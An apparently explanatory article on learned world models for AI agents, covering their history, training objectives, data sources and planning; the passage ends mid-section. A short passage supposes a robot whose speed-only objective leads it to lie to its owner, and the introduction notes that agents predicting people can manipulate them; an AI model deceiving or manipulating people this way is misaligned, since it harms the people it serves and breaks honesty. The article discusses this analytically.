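# Learned World Models in AI Agents and the Prediction of Human Behaviour

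## What a world model is and how an agent uses one

A world model is the part of an AI agent that predicts what will happen if the agent acts in a given way. Before it moves, a robot can use one to predict whether a cup will fall. A program that operates a web browser can use one to predict which page a click will open. An agent can then compare actions without trying each one, which matters when real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. The idea comes from psychology in the 1940s, and neural networks can now learn such models from recorded experience.

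People want to use agents in many settings that involve other people. A model that predicts what a customer will do next is technically the same sort of object as one that predicts how a cup will fall, but an agent can also use it to influence the customer. If the agent can forecast how someone will respond to each thing it might say, it can choose its words to produce a particular response, and some of that influence is manipulation.

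### The vocabulary, in one kitchen

Suppose a household robot is clearing the breakfast table and has to put a mug in the dishwasher. The agent is the program that decides what the robot does. Everything else is the environment, including the mug, the dishwasher and the mug's owner. By the usual convention, the robot's own arm is also part of the environment, because the program can send commands to the motors but cannot guarantee what the motors do.

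The state, $s$, is a full description of the environment at one moment, including where the mug stands, how much tea is left in it, whether the dishwasher door is open, and who is in the room. An action, $a$, is something the agent can do next, such as lifting the mug quickly or slowly. After each action the agent receives a reward, $r$, a number that scores the result. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, and in current systems it is usually a neural network.

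The robot does not control how the kitchen responds to its actions. The transition function, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the true probability of each next state $s'$, given the present state $s$ and the action $a$. The robot is not given this function. A world model is a learned approximation of it.

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, states the agent's task as finding the policy with the highest expected value of

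$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $T$ is the number of steps that count and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The number of steps ahead that the objective counts is the horizon. A robot with a horizon of one step gets full credit for balancing the mug on the edge of an overfull rack. With a longer horizon, the crash when the rack slides in counts too.

The robot receives only observations, such as camera frames and joint readings, which leave out parts of the state. From the side, a full mug looks like an empty one, and a single frame of a rolling mug does not show which way it is rolling. This situation is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, and World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the original technical sense of "world model" to it. (World Labs is a company that the computer scientist Fei-Fei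 Li founded to build world models.) Because its observations are incomplete, the agent needs some form of memory. Most modern world models keep a latent state, a compact list of numbers that summarises the situation, and update it with each new observation and action. If the camera recorded the owner pouring tea a minute ago, the latent state can retain that fact after the tea is out of view.

### Choosing with a model and without one

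A model-free robot learns its policy directly from experience. It lifts many mugs and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. A model-based robot uses an explicit world model to choose its actions.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a quick lift delivers the mug with probability 0.90 and breaks it with probability 0.10, while a slow lift delivers it with probability 0.99 and breaks it with probability 0.01. The designers award 10 points for delivery, subtract 50 for a breakage, and subtract 1 for the extra time a slow lift takes. The quick lift is then worth $0.90 \times 10 - 0.10 \times 50 = 4$ points on average, and the slow lift is worth $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 50 - 1 = 8.4$, so the robot should lift the mug slowly.

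The next morning the mug is a cheap one and the owner is late for work, so the designers cut the penalty for a breakage to 5 and raise the penalty for slowness to 3. The quick lift is now worth 8.5 and the slow lift 6.85, so the agent switches to the quick lift, although every probability is the same as before.

In this calculation, the world model supplied the probabilities, the objective supplied the points, and the planner compared the two options. In a realistic task, the planner has to search through a great many sequences of actions. For each sequence, the model has to produce a rollout, which is a chain of predicted steps, each starting from the one before.

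Oh treats this separation between learning how the world works and deciding what to do as a main reason to build world models, since an agent can keep its model when its goal changes. A purely model-free robot would have to practise lifting mugs again. The argument is reasonable, but a model is reusable only for goals that depend on things it predicts. A model that doesn't predict the tea's temperature won't help a robot whose owner wants the tea hot.

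The separation also makes faults easier to locate. Suppose the model mistakenly puts the quick lift's chance of a breakage at 0.01. Under the first set of points, the planner then computes 9.4 for the quick lift and chooses it, though it is really worth 4. The objective and the search are both sound, so the fault is in the model. This is called model exploitation, where planning picks an action because the model's error makes it look better than it is. The more options a planner searches, the more likely it is to find such an error. Model-free agents have no explicit forecast to exploit, and a trained policy acts immediately, so choosing between model-based and model-free agents involves a trade-off, and many systems combine the two approaches.

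### From Craik to learned models

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking works by modelling. One of his main examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls as the water does. On Craik's account, reasoning translates outside events into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into events. Someone who designs a bridge this way can find out whether it will bear a train without building it.

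Craik argued that an organism with a small-scale model in its head "of external reality and of its own possible actions" could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. A world model differs from a tide table, for example, because it includes the organism's own actions. Craik also noted that a working model is an analogy and is bound to break down somewhere.

Early AI researchers wrote their models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* gives the example of SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that answered questions about blocks on a tabletop. Hand-built models did not scale to more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model".

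The alternative was to learn the model, as Schmidhuber did in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990), which combined two neural networks. A model network predicted the agent's next inputs, including special "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that represented the reward. A control network chose the actions, and the training procedure worked backwards through the model's predictions to find which changes to the controller would reduce pain. One test was to balance a pole on a moving cart without information about speeds, which made the task partially observed. The best results came when exact equations of motion replaced the learned model. In that version, the pole stayed up for about 25 time steps before learning and sometimes for more than 1,000 within a few hundred trials, but never indefinitely.

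The paper discusses what can go wrong more openly than many later papers do. The model may be inaccurate, or the controller may keep repeating one action, so that the model never gets data about the alternatives and never improves.

Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, improved whole plans by passing them through a chain of learned models. In Richard Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), the agent uses its model in the background to improve its policy, then acts on that policy without planning between perception and action. Sutton designed Dyna to work with models that are "ofttimes incorrect".

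Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied the idea to raw video from a car-racing game. A vision network compressed each frame into 32 numbers. A memory network took those numbers and the driver's action and predicted a probability distribution over the next 32. They trained both networks on 10,000 runs of random driving. Only a third part, the controller, had access to the reward, which was the game's score. It had 867 parameters, compared with more than four million in the other two parts combined.

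The controller averaged 632 points with only the compressed frame. Adding the memory network's internal state raised the average to 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. This is decent evidence that learning to predict produces useful information for control. We can learn little about planning from it, because the controller never searched through possible futures and instead used a latent state that already summarised what was likely to come next.

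For a second experiment in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a version of the shooter *Doom* that the memory network generated. The player dodges fireballs and scores by staying alive. When the researchers moved the controller to the real game, it survived 1,092 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to pass.

That result depended on adding randomness to the model's predictions. With the randomness turned almost off, the controller averaged 2,086 steps in the generated game but only 193 in the real one, no better than random play. In early runs, Ha and Schmidhuber had noticed the controller moving in ways that kept the generated monsters from ever firing, which did not work in the real game. This is the same error as in the quick lift example, except that the model is a neural network instead of a set of invented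 probabilities. More randomness made such tricks harder to find, but too much hurt performance, and Ha and Schmidhuber had to test five settings in the real game to find which worked best.

### What people now call a world model

Since then the phrase has spread well beyond agents that choose actions. Li's essay for World Labs calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI and sorts current systems by what they output:

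- Renderers output observations, usually pixels for a human viewer. Video generators belong here, and so does Google's Genie 3, which produces scenes that a user can move through. Such a scene may look flawless and still have no consistent geometry behind it.
- Simulators output state: shapes, positions and physics that another program can compute with.
- Planners output actions, given an observation and a goal.

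This is a helpful way to sort products, but it differs from the division of labour in the kitchen example, where the planner uses a world model. World Labs would count a network that turns camera frames straight into arm movements as a planner, even though it might contain no separate predictor. Only some renderers predict the results of actions. Genie 3 does, because it generates what follows from the user's input, but a system that turns a written prompt into a fixed drone shot does not.

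Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, describes a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", and complains that the term is becoming a buzzword (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). Researchers disagree about whether a world model must predict the effects of actions. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robot manipulation, compares NVIDIA's definition, which centres on generating video, with that of Danijar Hafner and colleagues, who require predictions that depend on the action and prefer to predict latent states over raw images. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), proposes separate names: "predictive world models" for systems that support decisions and "generative world simulators" for systems that produce realistic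 sensory data.

When the term "world model" is left vague, two papers can both report strong progress without having comparable results. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task. Someone choosing a model for a robot should care about task performance, and good-looking video is weak evidence of that.

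The predictor can also be part of a larger network rather than a separate component. Oh distinguishes explicit world models, which one can run forward step by step, from implicit ones, which are predictive regularities that a large network has learned somewhere in its internal representations.

From here on, "world model" means a learned predictor of what happens next, given the current situation and an action. This is close to LeCun's sense. The definition excludes video generators that take no actions as input, but it allows predictions in the form of pixels, latent numbers or sentences.

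It also leaves open what the world contains. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) restricts the term to models of the physical world. Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?* defines the "world" as whatever environment the model operates in, such as a warehouse or a video game, and *Agentic World Modeling* includes websites and social settings. The wider usage is better for an agent that works around people.

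### People belong to the environment

Suppose the owner puts the mug down beside a laptop and turns to look out of the window. The robot moves the mug to the counter by the sink to wipe the table. When the owner turns back and wants some tea, they reach toward the laptop because they believe the mug is still there.

Now run the same scene with the owner watching. The robot makes the same movement and the mug ends up in the same place, but this time the owner reaches towards the sink. A description of where the objects are cannot tell the two cases apart at the moment before the reach. The state has to include the belief as well. Write it as a pair $(x, b)$, with $x$ for the physical arrangement and $b$ for what the owner believes about it. The function that a world model has to approximate is then

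$$p(x', b' \mid x, b, a)$$

Moving the mug changes $x$ in both versions of the scene. It changes $b$ only if the owner sees it happen.

Even a good physical model soon becomes inaccurate if it leaves out $b$, because the owner's hand is a physical object too, and where it moves next depends on $b$. A robot carrying a hot pan past the laptop needs to predict that movement correctly.

A world model doesn't need a variable labelled "belief" to do this. A network trained on enough recordings of people in kitchens might learn that people reach for things where they last saw them, and its latent state would then differ between the two scenes. Other people's minds are an extreme case of partial observation because cameras can't record beliefs. The robot has to infer what the owner believes from evidence such as which way the owner was facing.

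Some actions work almost entirely by changing the owner's belief, $b$. If the robot truthfully says that the mug is by the sink, the mug stays where it is, but the owner's belief changes, and so does the next reach. If the robot falsely says that the mug is already in the dishwasher, the owner gives up on the tea and leaves the table. A good enough world model will predict the results of both statements equally accurately. Which statement the robot makes depends on its objective, and if the objective counts only how soon the table is clear, the robot would choose the false one.

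## Choosing what the model predicts and training it

Someone who builds a world model for the kitchen robot first has to decide what it should predict. The model can predict the next camera frame, a compact representation of that frame, or just the rewards that will follow an action. The two smaller targets can be enough, because most of a frame is tablecloth, wall and shadow, and the robot needs very little of that to get a mug into a dishwasher. The choice matters because a network learns only what helps reduce its training error. If nothing in the objective depends on whether there is tea in the mug, the latent state probably won't include that information.

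### Predicting the next observation

The standard design for predicting observations is the recurrent state-space model, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2019) with an agent called PlaNet. It splits the latent state into two parts. The memory, $h_t$, follows from the previous step by a fixed calculation, while $z_t$ is a random draw. With $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$, the model is

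$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:} \quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{encoder:} \quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \\
\text{predictor:} \quad & \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{decoder:} \quad & \hat{o}_t \sim p(\hat{o}_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
\text{reward:} \quad & \hat{r}_t \sim p(\hat{r}_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the owner poured tea a minute ago and now stands between the fridge and the table. The memory can retain the fact that the tea was poured, and the random part can represent the two directions in which the owner may walk. Hafner and colleagues found that PlaNet needed both. With only the memory, the model can predict just one future, and a planner easily exploits its inaccuracies. Information is hard to retain for more than a few steps if the model has only random draws.

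The encoder and the predictor both produce a latent state, but the encoder uses the new frame, while the predictor has only the memory. A rollout has no new frames, so the model samples $\hat{z}_t$ from the predictor, feeds it back into the memory with the next action, and repeats. It doesn't need to generate images. PlaNet uses its decoder to provide a training signal, but not for planning.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, kept this structure for DreamerV3, an agent that they ran on more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. They added a network that predicts whether the episode will continue, and they train the whole model to minimise

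$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

- The prediction loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, is high when the model gave a low probability to the frame that the camera recorded, to the reward that the agent received, or to whether the episode went on.
- The dynamics loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$, measures how far the predictor's distribution is from the encoder's, using a standard measure called the KL divergence. It moves the predictor towards the encoder.
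- The representation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, takes the same measurement but moves the encoder towards the predictor, so that latent states become easier to predict.

The representation loss can encourage the model to leave information out of the latent state, because that is the easiest way to make the state predictable. This is one reason for the loss's low weight. Hafner and colleagues also stop counting the dynamics and representation losses once they fall below a small threshold (about 1.44 bits), so that training focuses on the prediction loss. The prediction loss discourages leaving information out, since the decoder can't put the mug in the right place if the latent state doesn't include where the mug is.

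Hafner and colleagues tested how much reconstructing frames contributes to DreamerV3's performance. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the reconstruction errors or the reward and value errors from shaping the model's latent state. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction errors, so in this architecture, at least, the model learns a lot from frames that it doesn't learn from rewards.

The drawback is that a pixel's weight in the loss doesn't depend on its importance. A detailed 3D scene is full of texture that is irrelevant to any decision, while the ball in an old video game may be only a few pixels. Earlier versions of Dreamer needed a different weight on the representation loss for each kind of scene, and much of the engineering in DreamerV3 went into removing that need.

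### Predicting a representation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains without a decoder. The model encodes the next frame and tries to predict that encoding. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach because some parts of a scene are predictable, such as the path of a moving object, while others are unpredictable, such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. A model that has to produce pixels puts effort into predicting the unpredictable details as well.

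Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a particularly simple JEPA on recorded video and actions. Leaving out one term, a training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder turns each frame $o_t$ of a short clip into a vector $z_t$ of 192 numbers.
2. The predictor takes $z_t$ and the recorded action $a_t$ and outputs a guess, $\hat{z}_{t+1}$.
3. The loss is the squared distance $\lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$ between the guess and the encoding of the frame that actually came next.
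4. The training procedure adjusts both networks to reduce that loss.

As it stands, this fails because the encoder and predictor can both output 192 zeros for every frame, which makes every prediction correct. The loss is then at its minimum, but a mug on the table has the same latent state as a mug in pieces on the floor. Researchers call this collapse. The recurrent state-space model has some protection against it, because a decoder can't produce two different frames from identical inputs.

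The missing term is a regulariser, an addition to the loss that rules out unwanted solutions. LeWorldModel uses one called SIGReg (short for Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer), which pushes the encodings in a batch to spread out like a bell curve in every direction. Maes and colleagues pick 1,024 random directions in the latent space and project all the encodings onto each one, which gives a list of numbers per direction. A statistical test measures how far each list is from a standard bell curve, and SIGReg is the average of the results. If the encoder has collapsed, every list is one number repeated, which looks nothing like a bell curve, so the penalty is large. The full loss is

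$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

where $Z$ is the batch of encodings and $\lambda$ is a weight, 0.1 by default. A theorem of Cramér and Wold guarantees that a distribution that matches the bell curve along every direction also matches it as a whole. With 1,024 directions the match is approximate, but the number of directions made almost no difference to the results.

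Other JEPAs guard against collapse differently. V-JEPA 2 computes its targets with a second encoder that isn't trained directly. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. This works in practice, though Maes and colleagues point out that it doesn't in general minimise any well-defined objective. DINO-WM uses an encoder that other researchers trained on a huge collection of images. Freezing this encoder prevents collapse but also stops it from adapting to the kitchen. PLDM, the closest predecessor of LeWorldModel, has a loss with seven terms and six weights to tune.

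Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation World Model*, object to SIGReg itself because its bell curve is a fixed assumption about how states of the world are distributed, which they expect to become restrictive as data and tasks grow. They train their encoder so that another network can tell from two encodings which action led from one to the other. If every frame had the same encoding, that network would have to produce different actions from identical inputs, so a collapsed encoder can't do well. Their system averaged 98.25% success on four simulated control tasks, against a published 85.75% for LeWorldModel, although the two figures don't come from paired runs. It has no forward predictor, so it isn't a world model in the sense used here. But the same idea can be combined with forward prediction, as in the Sensorimotor World Model in *AnyGoal* (2026), which learns forward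 prediction and action recovery together.

Preventing collapse doesn't guarantee that the encoding keeps the information a task needs. Maes and colleagues tested how well a linear readout could recover physical quantities from LeWorldModel's encodings of a simulated robot arm. The readout's correlation with the true value was 0.99 for the gripper's position but 0.12 for its rotation about the vertical axis. With DINO-WM's frozen encoder, the correlation for rotation was 0.83. A robot needs that rotation to hook a finger through a mug's handle, and LeWorldModel's low prediction loss doesn't show that it is missing.

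### Predicting only what decisions need

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, asked for even less. Their agent, MuZero, encodes its past observations into a latent state, and nothing in training requires that state to resemble the board or the screen. The model takes a stretch of recorded play and steps through the next five actions. After each one it updates the latent state and predicts

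- the immediate reward, which training compares with the reward that the agent received;
- the value, meaning the total reward to expect from here on, which training compares with how the game ended or, in Atari, with the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rest;
- the policy, which training compares with the moves that a search through the model preferred.

The loss is the sum of these errors over all the steps, plus a small penalty on large network weights.

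Schrittwieser and colleagues explain the approach in terms of value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment if a sequence of actions from the same starting point earns the same total reward in both. The model's intermediate states don't have to correspond to anything in the real environment.

In the mug example from the first section, a delivery earns 10 points, a breakage loses 50 and a slow lift loses 1. Suppose one kitchen has a blue mug on a striped cloth in morning sun, and another has a white mug on bare wood under a lamp. Almost every pixel differs, yet in both kitchens the quick lift is worth 4 points and the slow lift 8.4. If every longer sequence of actions also earns the same in both, a value-equivalent model can give the two kitchens the same latent state and still predict every reward correctly, whereas a model with a decoder needs different states to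 reconstruct the two images.

If a hairline crack doubles the blue mug's chance of breaking, the quick lift is worth $0.80 \times 10 - 0.20 \times 50 = -2$ points and the slow lift $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 50 - 1 = 7.8$. Lifting slowly is still the best action for both mugs, but each lift's value now differs between them, so a model trained to predict value has to distinguish them. Value equivalence is therefore a stricter requirement than agreement on the best action.

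Representing different kitchens with the same latent state causes problems when the goal changes. If the owner asks for white mugs on the top rack, the agent can't use that state to identify them, because it leaves out colour.

TD-MPC2, a later agent for continuous control, learns to predict rewards and values and also to match the encoding of the next observation, as a JEPA does (*stable-worldmodel*, 2026). Matching the encoding gives it something to learn from when rewards are rare, but doesn't seem to be enough alone. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained several world models without any reward and then used them to plan towards goal images in five simulated tasks. TD-MPC2 came last, with an average success rate of 17.7%, compared with 30.2% for DreamerV3. This is an unfair test of TD-MPC2 as an agent, since it was designed to be trained with rewards, but the result suggests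 that its latent state depends heavily on them.

### Where the training data comes from

Whatever the target, the model learns from transitions that somebody or something recorded, and every source leaves gaps.

Training data is easiest to collect from random behaviour. PlaNet starts with a few random episodes, and Ha and Schmidhuber trained their racing model on random behaviour alone. A robot acting at random makes many mistakes, so its model learns what happens when a mug is pushed off the table. But the robot almost never completes a task that needs many correct steps in a row. Finding a diamond in the video game *Minecraft*, for example, requires obtaining 12 items in sequence, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes. A model trained on random play would see many examples of early steps such as punching trees, but would learn nothing about diamonds.

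The usual remedy is to let the agent collect its own data. PlaNet plans with its partly trained model, adds some noise to the chosen actions, stores the resulting episode and trains again. When the model overestimates the reward for an action, the agent tends to try that action, and the lower reward it actually receives goes into the training data. Underestimates can last, as Schmidhuber warned in 1990. For example, a robot that breaks two mugs early on by lifting them quickly may stop lifting quickly and never correct its estimate. Adding noise to the actions only partly solves this problem.

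Agents are also slow to collect their own data outside a simulator. Hafner and colleagues report that every DreamerV3 agent they trained on *Minecraft* found diamonds within 100 million steps. At the game's normal speed, that is about 58 days of continuous play, and few people would let a robot practise with their belongings for that long.

Robotics researchers often use recordings of people or programs performing tasks. Maes and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes per task, and for one task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, all the episodes came from an expert. Experts rarely drop things, so a model trained on their recordings learns little about what happens when something is dropped. In a model like LeWorldModel, this gap affects both the encoder and the predictor, because both learn from the same recordings.

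Recorded actions have another problem, which will matter more once the model has to predict people. Suppose a person steering the robot arm by remote control notices hairline cracks that the camera is too coarse to show, and lifts cracked mugs slowly. Slow lifts may then end in breakages more often than quick ones, and a model trained on the recordings would predict that lifting slowly breaks mugs. This can't happen with assigned actions, which the system or an experimenter sets, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the state of the mug. Random actions meet this condition, although they are uninformative in many other ways.

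The largest source by far is ordinary video, which shows what happens but seldom which action caused it. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches of a clip and predicting the representation of the hidden parts. Because this stage included no actions, the model could predict that a falling cup would keep falling, but not what would happen if the robot caught it. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of recordings from a remote-controlled robot arm, including both successes and failures. Each action was seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening between consecutive frames. Part of the loss measured the predictor's error when it continued from its own output, as it would have to in a rollout.

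The resulting model controlled arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data. Over ten trials per task in each lab, it picked up and placed a cup 80% of the time and a box 65% of the time when given a series of images showing the intermediate goals. These are good results for 62 hours of training data. The model was sensitive to the camera's position, because it has to infer from the image alone which direction is "left" for the arm. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

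Song and colleagues train on video that lacks action labels by using captions instead. They turn the numerical actions in seven control datasets into sentences, such as an instruction to move 2 left and 4 up, and train one predictor on these together with captioned videos and before-and-after image pairs labelled with the editing instruction. Adding the images and videos raised the predictor's average planning score from 59.3 to 61.6. The benefit was larger when they reworded the actions. The score of the model trained only on control data then fell by 6.8 points, while the score of the model trained on all the data hardly changed. A caption is still a weaker label than an action, because it describes what changed in the scene but often doesn't show whether the agent could have caused the change.

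### Video models that respond to actions

Google's Genie 3 has the same prediction target as PlaNet and DreamerV3, namely observations. Yuan and colleagues class the original Genie with Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of video models, as systems that generate visual observations conditioned on actions. When an agent has to choose an action, PlaNet compares thousands of action sequences without generating any images, whereas a video generator has to generate each candidate future before that future can be evaluated.

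Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with a Cosmos model adapted to the same robot data, using both to plan on the same kind of graphics card. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though it considered ten times as many candidates in each round of its search. In ten trials each, V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed a cup eight times and Cosmos never did. Both grasped a box in two of ten trials. The comparison somewhat favours V-JEPA 2, because a faster model can search more and because its developers ran the test.

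Song and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They gave LaLa-World and a generative model called RAEv2 the same training data, the same frozen image encoder and predictors of about the same size. RAEv2 is a diffusion model, which makes a prediction by starting from noise and removing it over several passes. Within 12 hours of training on eight H100 chips, LaLa-World reached an average planning score of 59.4%, against a best of 48.0% for RAEv2 with five passes per prediction. It also planned 13.9 times faster. With one pass, RAEv2 was only 2.9 times slower than LaLa-World, but its plans were worse. Diffusion models often use many more than five passes, so RAEv2 might score higher with more. The researchers estimated that a test with 50 passes would take 25 days, and an agent that needed that many for every imagined step would be too slow for most kitchen tasks.

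These objections to video models don't apply when the frames themselves are needed, as when a person explores a generated scene or a policy that takes camera images as input is trained in simulation.

### What speaks for each target

The models in this section differ enormously in what they take to train.

| Model | What it predicts | Training data | Size and training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, on *Minecraft* | Frames, rewards, end of episode | 100 million steps of its own play | One GPU for nine days |
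| LeWorldModel | Representation of the next frame | 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes per task | 15 million parameters; one GPU for a few hours |
| V-JEPA 2 | Representation of hidden patches, then of the next frame | Over 1 million hours of video, then under 62 hours of robot data | Encoder of 1 billion parameters and predictor of 300 million; roughly seven years of GPU time for the encoder |
| MuZero, on Atari | Reward, value, policy | 20 billion frames of its own play, or 200 million in a thriftier version | 12 hours |

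Training times on different hardware aren't directly comparable, but the data column is informative. Reward and value are the right targets when the reward is fixed, known in advance and easy to collect. A household robot meets none of these conditions, but board games meet all of them, and MuZero matched the playing strength of its predecessor AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules.

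Reconstruction suits an agent that can collect its own experience but gets few rewards. DreamerV3, from 2023, is still a strong argument for it. Hafner and colleagues report that it beat MuZero on Atari at 200 million frames with a fraction of the computing power. A decoder also lets the builder see what the model predicts, which helps when something goes wrong. JEPA researchers often train a decoder afterwards only for this purpose.

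Predicting representations is the best fit when there is plenty of video, little robot data and no reward, and the agent must plan quickly. LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. How well it plans is less clear. In the published results that Yuan and colleagues collected, the two models are about level over four tasks, with LeWorldModel at 85.75% and DINO-WM at 84.75%. In tests by Song and colleagues, whose co-authors include Maes, LeWorldModel averaged 28.1% and DINO-WM 62.3% over five mostly different tasks. In *Beyond a Single Latent Space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026), LeWorldModel's average success fell from 59.1% with the goal 50 steps away to 38.6% with the goal 100 steps away.

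Song and colleagues' results also suggest that the prediction target may matter less than the encoder. The three models with a frozen encoder from large-scale pretraining scored between 62.3% and 72.1%, while those that learned visual features only from the task recordings scored between 17.7% and 30.2%, whether they predicted frames or representations. With a modest dataset, a good pretrained encoder is probably the first thing to try.

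For a robot that works around people, each training target can leave out different information. The direction the owner is facing affects only a handful of pixels, so a reconstruction loss barely increases if the latent state omits it. A JEPA will keep this information if it helps predict the next encoding, but it may not help when that encoding is only a quarter of a second ahead. A model trained only on reward will represent the owner's beliefs to the extent that they affect the reward.

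## Planning with a trained model

A planner turns a world model's predictions into a choice of action. Suppose the kitchen robot has to carry a tray of mugs to the dishwasher. The short route passes behind the owner's chair. The model predicts that the robot gets through with probability 0.9, for a reward of 10, and that otherwise the owner pushes the chair back into the tray, for a reward of −20. The long route goes around the table. It always works but takes more time, so it is worth 6 for certain. The short route is worth

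$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 7$$

so the planner takes the short route. If $p$ is the true probability of getting through, the short route is worth $30p - 20$, which is more than 6 when $p$ is above about 0.87. The robot has therefore made the right choice only if the model's 0.9 is at most about three percentage points too high.

Many models generate one possible future at a time instead of outputting the probability of 0.9, so a rollout of the short route ends in either 10 or −20. A planner that generated one rollout per route would choose the long route one time in ten. Averaging more rollouts reduces the error, but slowly. With 100 rollouts, the standard error of the average is still 0.9, almost as large as the difference in expected value between the two routes.

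A planner usually has far more than two options. If each action of a robot arm consists of seven numbers, a plan of 12 actions contains 84 numbers, and no planner can try every combination of values.

### Refining sampled plans

The cross-entropy method looks for a good plan by guessing, keeping the best guesses, and guessing again near them. PlaNet uses it as follows:

1. Start with a bell curve for every number in the plan, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
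2. Draw 1,000 candidate plans of 12 actions each from these curves.
3. Roll out each candidate through the world model and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Keep the 100 candidates with the highest totals, and refit the curves to them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds in all. The final plan consists of the means of the curves.
6. Carry out only the first action of that plan, take in the new camera frame, and start again from step 1.

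Step 6 is replanning, which engineers call model-predictive control. PlaNet computes 10,000 rollouts, or 120,000 predicted steps, for every action it takes. Hafner and colleagues found that repeatedly refining plans improved performance on all six of their simulated control tasks, compared with picking the best of 1,000 random plans. They generate only one rollout per candidate so that they can test more candidates, though this makes each estimate less precise. A single rollout would be a poor choice for the robot with the tray, because its reward depends heavily on luck.

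Replanning lets the robot react to events the plan didn't anticipate, such as turning back if the chair starts to move. But the planner doesn't account for this when it compares the routes, because each candidate is a fixed list of actions. Suppose turning back loses the robot 2 points, so that it still earns 4 by the long route. Setting out on the short route is then worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 4 = 9.4$, but the planner still computes 7. If the long route were worth 8, the planner would wrongly choose it over the short one.

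Assran and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to control real robot arms with V-JEPA 2. Their planner searches for actions that bring the predicted representation as close as possible to the representation of a goal image, without using rewards. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The arm worked towards these for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. At 16 seconds per action, planning alone takes almost five minutes for these 18 steps, even though the planner looked only one action ahead in the timed runs.

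Assran and colleagues compared this system with Octo, a policy that outputs actions directly. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million robot recordings, and Assran's team trained it further on the dataset that V-JEPA 2's predictor had learned from. Both systems moved the empty gripper to its target in every trial. Octo picked up and placed the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%, compared with 80% and 65% for V-JEPA 2. The difference is large, but the individual figures are noisy. V-JEPA 2 grasped the box in 25% of the trials that tested grasping alone, but completed the longer task, which includes a grasp, in 65%. The intermediate goal images may partly explain this.

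Somebody has to supply those images, because without them the planner would have to look much further ahead, where prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Zhao and colleagues have the agent find its own intermediate goals. One model predicts the result of a sequence of actions, and the planner uses it to choose a rough route. A second, more detailed model then finds the actions that lead from each point on the route to the next. As the goal moved from 50 to 100 steps away, the agent's average success rate fell from 84.4% to 69.5%, while LeWorldModel's fell from 59.1% to 38.6%. LeWorldModel plans at only one level, but the two systems also learn their representations differently, so the planner may not account for the whole difference.

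### How many failures are the planner's fault

When a robot fails at a task, the model may have predicted badly, or the planner may have missed a plan that the model would have scored correctly. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* by keeping three published models fixed and changing only how the planner, the cross-entropy method, draws candidate plans.

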